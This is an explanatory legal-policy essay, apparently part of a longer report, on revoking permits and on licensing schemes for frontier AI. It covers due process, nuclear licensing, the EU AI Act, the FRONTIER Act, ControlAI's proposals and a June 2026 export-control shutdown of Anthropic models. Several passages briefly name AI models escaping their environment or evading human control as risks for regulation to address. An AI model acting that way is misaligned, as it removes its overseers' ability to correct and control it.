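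Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, replied that by the time of the American founding only courts revoked patents in ordinary cases, by scire facias. The Privy Council's last few cases all concerned munitions in wartime. In one, in 1810, the Attorney-General called scire facias the "usual manner" of revoking a patent and suggested that the council might act if a danger was "very pressing and imminent". Gorsuch also denied that the power to grant something includes the power to take it back, arguing that people who give presents can't reclaim them whenever they like.

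His main concern was the agency judges' independence. The director of the Patent Office serves at the President's pleasure and chooses which judges hear a case. If they reach a result the director dislikes, the director can add more judges and order a rehearing.

Gorsuch's account of the history fits the case of John Wilkinson's cannon patent, where the council was a last resort. But that history matters less for licences, because a licence transfers no property, while an inventor has a reasonable claim to own an invention. A licence to run an AI model looks more like the toll bridge franchise, so Congress could almost certainly let an agency revoke one.

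The worry about independence is harder to dismiss. Charles II replaced the chief justice in the middle of the London case, and a minister who could choose an AI regulator's judges would have a similar advantage. The majority partly answered this worry by noting that a patent owner could appeal from the agency to a court. It left open whether the scheme would be constitutional without that appeal. It also warned against reading the decision to mean that patents aren't property for due process purposes, so an agency that cancels one must still follow a fair procedure.

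### Written notice and a second chance

The basic rule for federal agencies is section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code. Its text, on GovInfo, makes revocation lawful only if the agency has given the licence holder two things before it starts proceedings:

- written notice of "the facts or conduct which may warrant the action"
- an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements"

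The holder can therefore show that it never broke the rules or start following them. The same requirements apply to suspension, so an agency can't avoid them by choosing the milder penalty.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) applies the rule to people who make or sell explosives. Under ATF's *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance*, officials must first explain why they are considering revoking a licence. The holder has fifteen days from receiving the notice to reply with facts, arguments or proposals for a settlement.

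An AI developer might receive notice that testers had bypassed its model's block on questions about biological weapons. The developer might end the matter by showing that the model's answers would not help an attacker, or by strengthening the block. A second chance is less useful if the developer can't undo the mistake, for example because it has already published the model's weights.

The rule has two exceptions. An agency can skip the warning if the holder broke the rules wilfully, as a developer would by hiding bad test results, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The second exception is very broad, because an official who wants to act quickly can nearly always find some public interest in doing so. The explosives regulation limits this danger a little by requiring officials to state in the notice that they are relying on an exception, so the holder knows what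 to dispute.

These exceptions remove only the warning requirement. The agency must still comply with the Constitution and with any hearing procedure that another statute requires. Export-control decisions, such as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, are largely exempt from section 558(c).

### Does the holder have anything to lose?

The Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". The rule also protects companies, but a company that wants a hearing must first show that its licence counts as property.

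The leading case is *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract. The university decided not to renew it and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that Roth had no right to a reason or a hearing, because the contract had promised one year's work and he had received it. To have a property interest in a benefit, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and hoping to keep it is not enough.

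An AI developer's claim to keep its licence would therefore depend on the licence's wording. If the licence had no end date and the state could revoke it only for listed reasons, the developer would be entitled to keep it for as long as it followed the rules. A fixed-term licence, such as one lasting a year, would give the developer a weaker claim, because the entitlement would end with the term and the developer would then become an ordinary applicant again.

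A developer that had never held a licence would probably have no entitlement, even if it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars preparing a model. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who work at organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, warn in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that it might still sue. They analyse how a US licensing law could survive in court, and advise lawmakers to state exactly when an entitlement begins and to start certification early, even when a model is only an idea. They also recommend licences that lapse unless the holder renews them in time.

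The last sentence of section 558(c), in FindLaw's *5 U.S.C. § 558*, lets a holder who applies for renewal in time keep the licence until the agency makes a final decision, so a regulator can't end a licence by failing to act on the application.

Repeated renewals can also create an entitlement. On the same day as *Roth*, the Supreme Court decided *Perry v. Sindermann*, about a teacher who had worked in Texas state colleges for ten years on one-year contracts. The Court held that Sindermann should have the chance to prove that his college had an unwritten tenure system. An AI regulator that renewed every licence automatically for ten years might face the same argument.

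Short licences also have the drawback of giving officials power that courts rarely check. A developer that must ask for permission every year has good reason to keep the government happy, whatever the licence says. The English towns that surrendered their charters to Charles II were in a similar position.

### A hearing before or after?

When a licence does count as property, the holder and the government usually argue about when the hearing must happen. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia law that suspended the licence of any uninsured driver who had an accident, unless the driver deposited enough money to cover the possible damages. Bell, a clergyman who needed a car to reach his rural congregations, wanted to argue that his accident wasn't his fault. Georgia replied that fault was irrelevant at that stage. Because the rest of Georgia's scheme depended on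 fault, the Court held that before suspending a licence, the state must decide whether there was a "reasonable possibility" of a judgment against the driver.

*Bell* suggests that a hearing must address the issue the revocation really depends on. If the law let a regulator revoke a licence because a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would need a chance to dispute that it could. But the regulator wouldn't need a full trial first, since Georgia only had to show a reasonable possibility that the driver would be held liable. Mark and Scher think it's unclear how *Bell* would apply to a revocation based on a model's abilities, because those abilities may not be anyone's fault.

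Five years later the Court was less generous. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports, and offered him a full hearing only afterwards. The Court found this acceptable. It weighed three factors, which courts still use, and each of them could favour either side in a dispute over an AI licence:

| Factor | Reasons to hold the hearing first | Reasons to act first |
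|---|---|---|
| The private interest | The developer might lose most of its income | A large company can usually survive a short suspension |
| The risk of a mistake, and how much more procedure would reduce it | Tests of AI models are unreliable, and the developer knows the model best | A hearing adds little if anyone can repeat the test and get the same result |
| The government's interest, including the burden of more procedure | Waiting costs little if people have used the model for months without harm | Somebody might use the model in an attack during the delay |

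The third factor would probably decide most cases. Courts have let officials act before any hearing to destroy diseased food, collect taxes and seize enemy property in wartime. In 1979 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts suspend the licences of drivers who refused a breath test before they had a hearing. Mark and Scher argue that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than diseased food, so a court would probably let the government act before a hearing in an emergency.

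However, the size of the danger can't settle the matter alone. An inspector can usually tell whether meat is rotten, but experts might disagree about whether a model could help anyone build a weapon. The less certain the danger is, the more a hearing would help avoid a mistake. Mark and Scher accept that the government would need evidence of an impending emergency, but their summary calls due-process concerns "negligible", which seems an understatement given what they write about *Bell*.

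A developer could also complain that the regulator had singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village refused to connect a homeowner to the water supply unless she gave it rights over a 33-foot strip of her land, though it had asked other owners for 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her to claim that the larger demand was irrational and therefore unconstitutional. Mark and Scher doubt that an AI developer would win such a claim, but they advise regulators to record why they treated one company differently from its rivals.

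### How English law handles the same problem

England has no written constitution, so its courts rely on natural justice, the principle that a decision-maker must be unbiased and hear the person affected. In 1723, thirty-nine years after the Massachusetts judgment, the Court of King's Bench made Cambridge University restore the scholar Richard Bentley's degrees because the university had removed them without a hearing. One judge observed that even God had heard Adam's defence before sentencing him.

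In *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), a case about a man who wanted a licence to manage boxers, the judge Sir Robert Megarry explained how much procedure licence holders and applicants could expect. Someone about to lose a licence should get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before an unbiased tribunal. A first-time applicant can expect little more than an honest decision. Someone applying for renewal should get more than a new applicant, because they have reason to expect a renewal unless something has changed. Megarry's approach gives people with fixed-term licences more protection than *Roth* does.

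Parliament often adds a right of appeal. Under the Licensing Act 2003, if a council in England or Wales revokes a pub's licence after an ordinary review, the landlord has 21 days to appeal to the magistrates. The revocation doesn't take effect until that time has passed or the magistrates have decided the appeal, so the pub can stay open for months. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer could keep running a model during an appeal over whether it was safe.

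The Act has a faster procedure for pubs that the police associate with serious crime or disorder. The council must consider within 48 hours whether to suspend the licence, and it can do so before it hears from the landlord. If the landlord then objects, the council must hold a hearing within another 48 hours. This is a sensible way to combine a quick decision with a fair one, except that weekends and public holidays don't count towards either deadline. The resulting delay may be acceptable for a pub but too long for a regulator dealing with an AI model.

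### How a nuclear licence ends

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because an accident could harm a great many people, and because Congress planned in some detail for the loss of a licence. An American power company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor. The licence lasts up to forty years, and the commission can renew it. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives these grounds for revocation:

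- The holder made an important false statement in its application or in other information that the commission required.
- The commission has learned of conditions that would have justified refusing the licence in the first place.
- The holder has not built or run the plant as its permit or licence requires.
- The holder has broken the Act or the commission's regulations.

Coke would have recognised false statements as a reason to annul a grant, and the Crown accused the Massachusetts Bay Company of breaking the terms of its charter. Revocation for newly discovered conditions is different because it doesn't require wrongdoing. If geologists found a dangerous fault line under a reactor, the commission could revoke the licence of an honest and careful company. This ground would suit AI well, since a developer might test a model properly and still discover a dangerous ability after release.

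The commission must normally follow the notice-and-compliance rule now in section 558(c). The details are in a regulation, 10 CFR 2.202. The commission sends the company an order that describes the violation or hazard and the action the commission proposes. The company normally has twenty days to answer and can demand a hearing.

The order can take effect immediately if the violation was wilful or if public health, safety or interest requires it, but the commission must give its reasons. The company can then ask the officer in charge of the case to lift the immediate effect, on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The plant stays shut while the officer considers whether there was enough evidence to act, but the company gets a quick decision on that question before the full hearing.

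In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered an immediate shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff. The suspension removed the danger and forced a change, so the commission did not need to revoke the owner's licence.

Revoking a licence doesn't make a reactor or its fuel safe, so the Act also lets the commission take control of them. After revocation, it can immediately take back the company's special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. In cases of extreme importance to national defence or public safety, it can seize the material, or enter the plant and run it, before following any of the usual procedures. Section 188 lets it keep a plant running after revocation if the public needs the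 electricity. The government must pay the owner fair compensation for using the plant.

An AI licence would raise both of these problems. Model weights remain on a developer's computers after the developer loses its licence, just as fuel remains in a reactor. Customers might also depend on a model as they depend on a power station. A hospital that used a model to read scans, for example, would need time to find a replacement. But weights are much harder to take back than uranium, because a company that hands them over may have kept a copy.

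### Could a licence restrict speech?

Licensing AI raises a First Amendment issue that licensing reactors doesn't, because language models produce text and the First Amendment protects speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, or stopping speech before it happens, and Mark and Scher think an AI licence would probably count as a mild form of it.

Mark and Scher's argument depends on which parts of an AI system are speech. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with one another. It probably also protects text that people produce with a model, as it does their other writing. They doubt that it protects model weights, which are machine instructions no human can read. They draw on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software in which judges treated readable source code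 as speech, but not the version that only computers use. The Supreme Court has never decided any of these points.

If a licence does restrict speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to demand four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing the licence
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The same safeguards would presumably apply to revocation, since it also stops people from producing text in future. The burden of proof would cause the most trouble. Mark and Scher favour a system in which developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with new medicines. If the government has to justify every refusal, a developer could get a licence whenever nobody could prove that its model was dangerous, which might happen often with today's tests.

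The government could avoid this problem if a court decided that its safety tests had nothing to do with the content of speech, because courts are more lenient about rules on how people speak than about rules on what they say. A test of whether a model tries to escape its developer's control looks like a test of conduct, but it is harder to say the same of a test of whether the model will give instructions for making a biological weapon. If a court treated the weapon test as a rule about content, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose.

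Mark and Scher think it could do so for biological weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two listed terrorist groups, and didn't require proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher are less confident about loss of control, which some judges might find too abstract.

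But a good reason to restrict some speech doesn't necessarily justify revoking a whole licence. Most of what people write with a language model, such as emails, homework and computer code, is harmless. A revocation would stop all of it to prevent a few dangerous answers, so a court might ask why the regulator hadn't ordered the developer to block those answers instead. The City of London's lawyers made a similar point when they argued that the court should close the market and leave the corporation alone.

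### Is ordinary procedure too slow?

Mark and Scher worry most about speed. Before a federal agency makes an important rule, it normally has to send a draft to the White House budget office for a review that can take up to 90 days. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 if the rule is complicated. The agency must answer the comments and send the final version back to the budget office for up to 90 more days of review. The waiting periods alone can total 210 to 360 days.

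Another law requires an agency to get approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people. Mark and Scher say this takes 208 days in total, but the steps they list add up to 268 if the budget office's review is included. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from most of these requirements.

However, these delays apply to making rules, not to revoking a particular licence. Section 558(c) sets no minimum waiting period and lets an agency skip the warning when safety requires it. A regulator that already had good rules could suspend a licence within a day.

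The rules are hard to keep up to date. If a new type of model passed every official test but was still dangerous, the regulator might have no lawful ground to act against it. If the regulator revoked the licence anyway, a court could find the decision arbitrary, because the developer had done everything the rules required. The Atomic Energy Act's ground for newly discovered conditions would help, since it can apply to dangers that nobody listed in advance.

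Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause". In 2003, the government issued rules without advance comment that let it revoke the certificates of pilots it considered security risks. An appeals court accepted this even though more than a year had passed since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mark and Scher cite an official survey from 2012 which found that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But courts interpret the exception narrowly. One judge blocked the COVID-19 mask requirement on public transport partly because the agency had misused the exception.

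A limited exemption from public comment for urgent changes to safety tests therefore seems reasonable, but a general one would remove one of the few stages at which outside researchers can tell a regulator that its test doesn't work. A faulty test would lead to mistaken revocations.

Congress would have to legislate in any case. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides questions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that regulating AI is such a question, and in 2025 they found no agency with the power to license frontier models. Perhaps the closest was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can publish standards for AI but can't penalise a developer that ignores them.

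## Which laws and proposals would make permission for frontier AI revocable?

Only a few schemes for governing frontier AI would give developers a revocable licence. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed one, and some researchers have designed others. The laws and bills with the most official backing instead let developers build models without approval, and either give officials the power to stop a particular model or require the developer to complete a form.

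Under a licence, the developer must persuade the state before it starts, and loses its permission if it breaks the terms. If the state has only a power to stop the developer, it must notice a problem and act. Depending on the scheme, permission might cover a whole company, one training run, a finished model, a particular use of that model, or the private inspectors who check it.

### Permission for the company

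In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take licences away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require companies building sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body. Companies would have to test models before release and report incidents to keep their licences.

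Neither proposal became law. The senators' framework remained an outline, and in 2025 they introduced a narrower bill about testing. By then Altman had changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Recent American texts replace the company licence with registration. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If such a developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the official who receives it cannot refuse or withdraw it. A developer that doesn't file would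 owe $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company of that size, though a court could also order it to comply.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar. The version in Assembly bill 9449, which has a start date of 1 January 2027, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to file a statement every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. This version creates no licence and no power to revoke anything.

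Both texts require the developer to name a contact person, but only to answer inquiries. Neither says that giving an order to this person counts as delivering it to the company.

The federal testing framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary on its face, so it isn't a licence either. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Since nobody could get permission to build the banned systems, there would be no permission to revoke.

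### Permission to train

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that countries turn their AI safety institutes into regulators. A developer would need a training licence before using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model. In its application, the developer would have to explain how it would control the risks, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous.

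Data centres and cloud companies would need a separate compute licence if their machines could perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. A data centre running at exactly that speed would take a little over three years to reach the training threshold, so one unlicensed site could hardly train a covered model alone. Ten of them working together could do it in about four months, which means the regulator couldn't rely on the compute licence to catch every large training run.

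If a developer broke any of four prohibitions, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its AI systems and seek criminal penalties. The prohibitions forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI without a convincing argument for its safety, AI that can escape its assigned environment, and AI that improves other AI. They would apply even to models too small to need a training licence.

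A separate version for the United Kingdom keeps ControlAI's licences and prohibitions but leaves out the sentence about taking licences away and deleting systems. Both versions would let a safety or security board order a model's shutdown, and neither mentions notice, a hearing or an appeal. A bill based on these short campaign documents might well add all three, but the omission is serious given the penalties. A regulator can restore a licence it wrongly suspended, but if it wrongly deletes the only copies of a model's weights, the developer must train the model again.

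Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a longer approval process, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeded some large threshold, and it has four main steps:

1. Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. It must describe the model and the timetable, estimate how the model's abilities will grow, and show that it has agreed safety and security measures in place.
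2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a list of requirements for release and plan an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the legal conditions of use, and instructions for keeping the model safe after release.

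Approval before training is meant to deal with theft of the model, since a regulator that first saw the model just before release would be too late to require better security.

### Permission for one use

A model that is safe for drafting letters may be unsafe for prescribing drugs, so some schemes license specific uses. ControlAI would require an application licence for products built on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the product made the model significantly more capable, so most small businesses should not have to wait for it.

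*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for each deployment, such as one system doing one job in one hospital. An assessor would score the system on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and record-keeping, and it would have to reach the threshold on every score. The authority could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, or if the evidence proved wrong, the system changed too much or regulators raised the thresholds. Insurers could refuse to cover anyone without a certificate.

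The last ground would let the state withdraw permission from a holder that had done nothing wrong, much as the Atomic Energy Act does when new dangers are discovered. Saparning describes no appeal. The scheme also wouldn't cover a dangerous model that a developer trained and kept for itself.

### Powers to stop a model

The European Union doesn't require AI developers to get a licence or prior approval before releasing a general-purpose model, but it can take a model off the market. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission if its model has unusually powerful capabilities, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must also assess and reduce the model's "systemic" risks.

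Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the company fails to comply with a request, intentionally or through negligence, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but for a recall, oddly, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, the harsher step, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, but legislators could easily have written this into the article.

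Article 94 gives the company the procedural rights set out in an EU regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must state its exact reasons and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. It can also accept binding commitments from the company and close the case. The company can challenge a binding decision in the EU courts, though the decision normally stays in force meanwhile. Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the main duties it enforces.

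The FRONTIER Act would create a comparable American power with much more detailed rules. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

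The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk more loosely than the word suggests, as one that is "present or impending". This definition concerns when the risk exists, not when the harm would happen. Read literally, it would cover a model that could help someone build a weapon several years from now.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. The developer could then request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have thirty days to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, which raises the same concern about independence that Justice Gorsuch had about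 the patent judges.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order any number of times, but only after making a new finding on the current facts each time. So the bill contains no permanent revocation, although repeated renewals would have much the same effect.

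No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. An interruption as long as Anthropic's in June 2026 could therefore begin and end before any judge had power to consider the evidence. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

The bill would also protect developers by making these orders the only way for the government to stop a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is presumably a response to the June letter, which came about six weeks before the date on the bill's text. But a department could still restrict a model on other grounds, and officials could choose their stated reasons to avoid the limit.

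### Licences for the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act's revocable licence would be held by private inspectors rather than AI developers. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to report on their safety at least every six months.

An Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke an inspector's licence on any of six grounds, including a misleading plan, a loss of independence from the industry and methods made obsolete by new technology. An inspector would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to pose an unacceptable catastrophic risk, unless the inspector had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

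This last rule gives inspectors a good reason to be strict. But the bill defines an acceptable level of risk as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh, so an inspector could approve a very dangerous model if its expected benefits were large enough. The bill doesn't fine a developer merely for rejecting an inspector's advice, though later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If an inspector lost its licence, the developer would need a new one, but the developer's models could stay online.

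*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license several competing private certifiers. A developer that met one certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The certifier would audit the developer every year and could revoke the protection if the developer broke the standards. The developer would also lose its protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

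A developer that lost its certificate could still train and sell models, but it would face lawsuits on the same terms as a company that had never joined. This might be a small threat to a rich company but a very large one to a company whose model had just helped somebody cause a disaster.

Competing certifiers might attract customers by being lenient. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. But a careful developer would lose its protection because of a rival's conduct, much as London's ordinary freemen suffered for their council's petition. Ball accepts that revocation is "a blunt instrument" and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct. Even then, the commission might hesitate to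 use it if one certifier covered half the industry.

The schemes vary widely in what a developer or inspector could do about a mistaken decision:

| Scheme | Who can withdraw permission or stop a model | Main grounds | Review in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licences | A national AI regulator | Breaking one of the four prohibitions | None |
| Saparning's certificate | The authority that certifies deployments | Incident, bad evidence, changed system or new thresholds | None |
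| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | A chance to respond, then the EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing, then a federal court after a final order |
| FRONTIER Act, inspector's licence | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Six listed failures | None specific to inspectors |
| Ball's legal protection | A private certifier | Failing the certifier's standards | None in the outline |

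An inspector under the FRONTIER Act could presumably still rely on section 558(c), the general American rule on notice and a second chance. That rule binds only federal agencies, so it probably wouldn't protect a developer that lost a private certificate.

### The case for asking first

Supporters of licensing argue that some harm can't be undone, so permission should come before the activity and depend on continued good conduct. *Certified Safe* illustrates this with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company began selling in 1937. The company had tested its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than a hundred people died before inspectors recovered the last 234 gallons. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

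A power of recall could not have helped the people who had already drunk the medicine, but the inspectors could find the remaining bottles. No one could find all the copies of a model's weights once they had been published or stolen.

Supporters also argue that competing developers have an incentive to cut their tests short, because the first to release a model keeps most of the profit, while the harm from a disaster would fall mainly on other people. Developers also know far more about their models than the government does, and a company that needs approval has to share what it knows. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a regulator could examine each one closely.

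This case is strongest for training and for the release of weights, because the state may not have another chance to intervene. It is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's computers, since the developer can switch it off within hours. A power to stop that model would give much of the same protection without making the developer wait for approval, if somebody noticed the danger in time.

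### The case against

Ball objects that regulators often come to serve the companies they regulate, which is called regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials who regulate a difficult technology depend on the companies' experts and gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable. An expensive licence could also protect the biggest developers from new competitors. But Ball concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades, and Altman's change of mind suggests that at least one leading developer no longer wanted them.

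Ball worries more about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose income AI threatens and who all have influence in Washington. An agency that could block any frontier model would give them one place to apply pressure. They might, for example, persuade it to require a licensed professional to check an AI system's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

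The government could also be tempted to misuse the agency's power. Under ControlAI's plan, one board would set the licensing thresholds and could order shutdowns. The plan's ban on AI that improves other AI would already cover much of the ordinary work at leading developers, which use models to write code and run experiments. If nearly every licence holder is breaking a rule, officials can choose whom to punish, as Charles II's government did with the English towns.

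Approval could also be too slow. *Certified Safe* notes that American drug regulators take six to ten months to review an application, after years of trials. Ball says that developers update some models almost weekly. Work would stop if a regulator examined every update, and if it examined only major releases, it would have to define "major". Underfunding could make the delays worse. Ball points out that Congress has not properly funded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support its work.

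The most difficult objection is that developers may be unable to prove a model is safe. Salvador admits that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release, or reliable experiments to test each one. A regulator that demanded real proof of safety might have to refuse every application. If it accepted weaker evidence, the licence would reassure the public more than it should.

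Aviation has much better tests, but certification has failed there too. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024. That figure excludes two crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft for twenty months. Because certification had not prevented the crashes, the power to withdraw approval mattered a great deal.

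These objections count against a broad licence with vague grounds more than against revocable permission in general. The lack of good tests is also a problem for the alternatives, because an official who wants to stop a model after release must still show that it is dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, a licence makes the developer wait, while a power to stop a model after release leaves the public bearing the risk in the meantime.

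### Should the company or the model lose permission?

Most of these schemes use training compute to decide which models they cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate large AI companies rather than individual models. They cite o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding because it spent longer on each question, yet its training almost certainly used too little compute for the model to fall under California's proposed AI safety law of that year.

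Compute is also hard to count. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, and a developer may use one model to produce examples for training another. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the extra compute counts in each case. Different states might decide differently, and developers could design their models to stay just below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to use spending to decide which developers a law covers, and give the example of a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Companies change more slowly than models, and a high threshold would exempt small firms. A test based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

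Some dangers also come from the company rather than any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. A capable model with no knowledge of biological weapons might work alongside a weaker model that has that knowledge. Rules that applied to each model separately could miss all of these dangers.

A company could try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already know how to treat related companies as one. The more serious objection is that small companies may eventually build dangerous models cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

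Their paper is about whom to regulate and has little on penalties, but it matters for revocation. If the permission belongs to the company, revocation would most obviously end its right to do any frontier work. The company then couldn't avoid the penalty by slightly changing a banned model and renaming it. But revocation would also stop its harmless models and the customers' work that depended on them, which is much the same complaint the City of London's lawyers made in 1683.

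The law can avoid this by using the company's size to decide who needs permission, and then withdrawing permission only for the dangerous activity. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come close to this approach. An order could cover a single use of a model or one group of customers. Unless the order exempted them, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by renaming the model.

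Revoking a company's permission for all its models makes more sense when the problem is the company itself. If a developer lied to the regulator about its tests of one model, officials would have little reason to trust what it said about the others. If it couldn't protect its weights from thieves, stopping one model would leave the others just as exposed to theft.

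## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

The United States had no law requiring a licence for frontier AI in June 2026, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law. He told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement eighteen days later, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

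Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter, and disables both models that night |
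| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress send Lutnick twelve questions |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

### An order that disclaimed licensing

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review because he thought it would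 hold back innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. Lutnick relied on other laws, so the letter didn't break the order, even though it had much the same effect as the licensing the order disclaimed.

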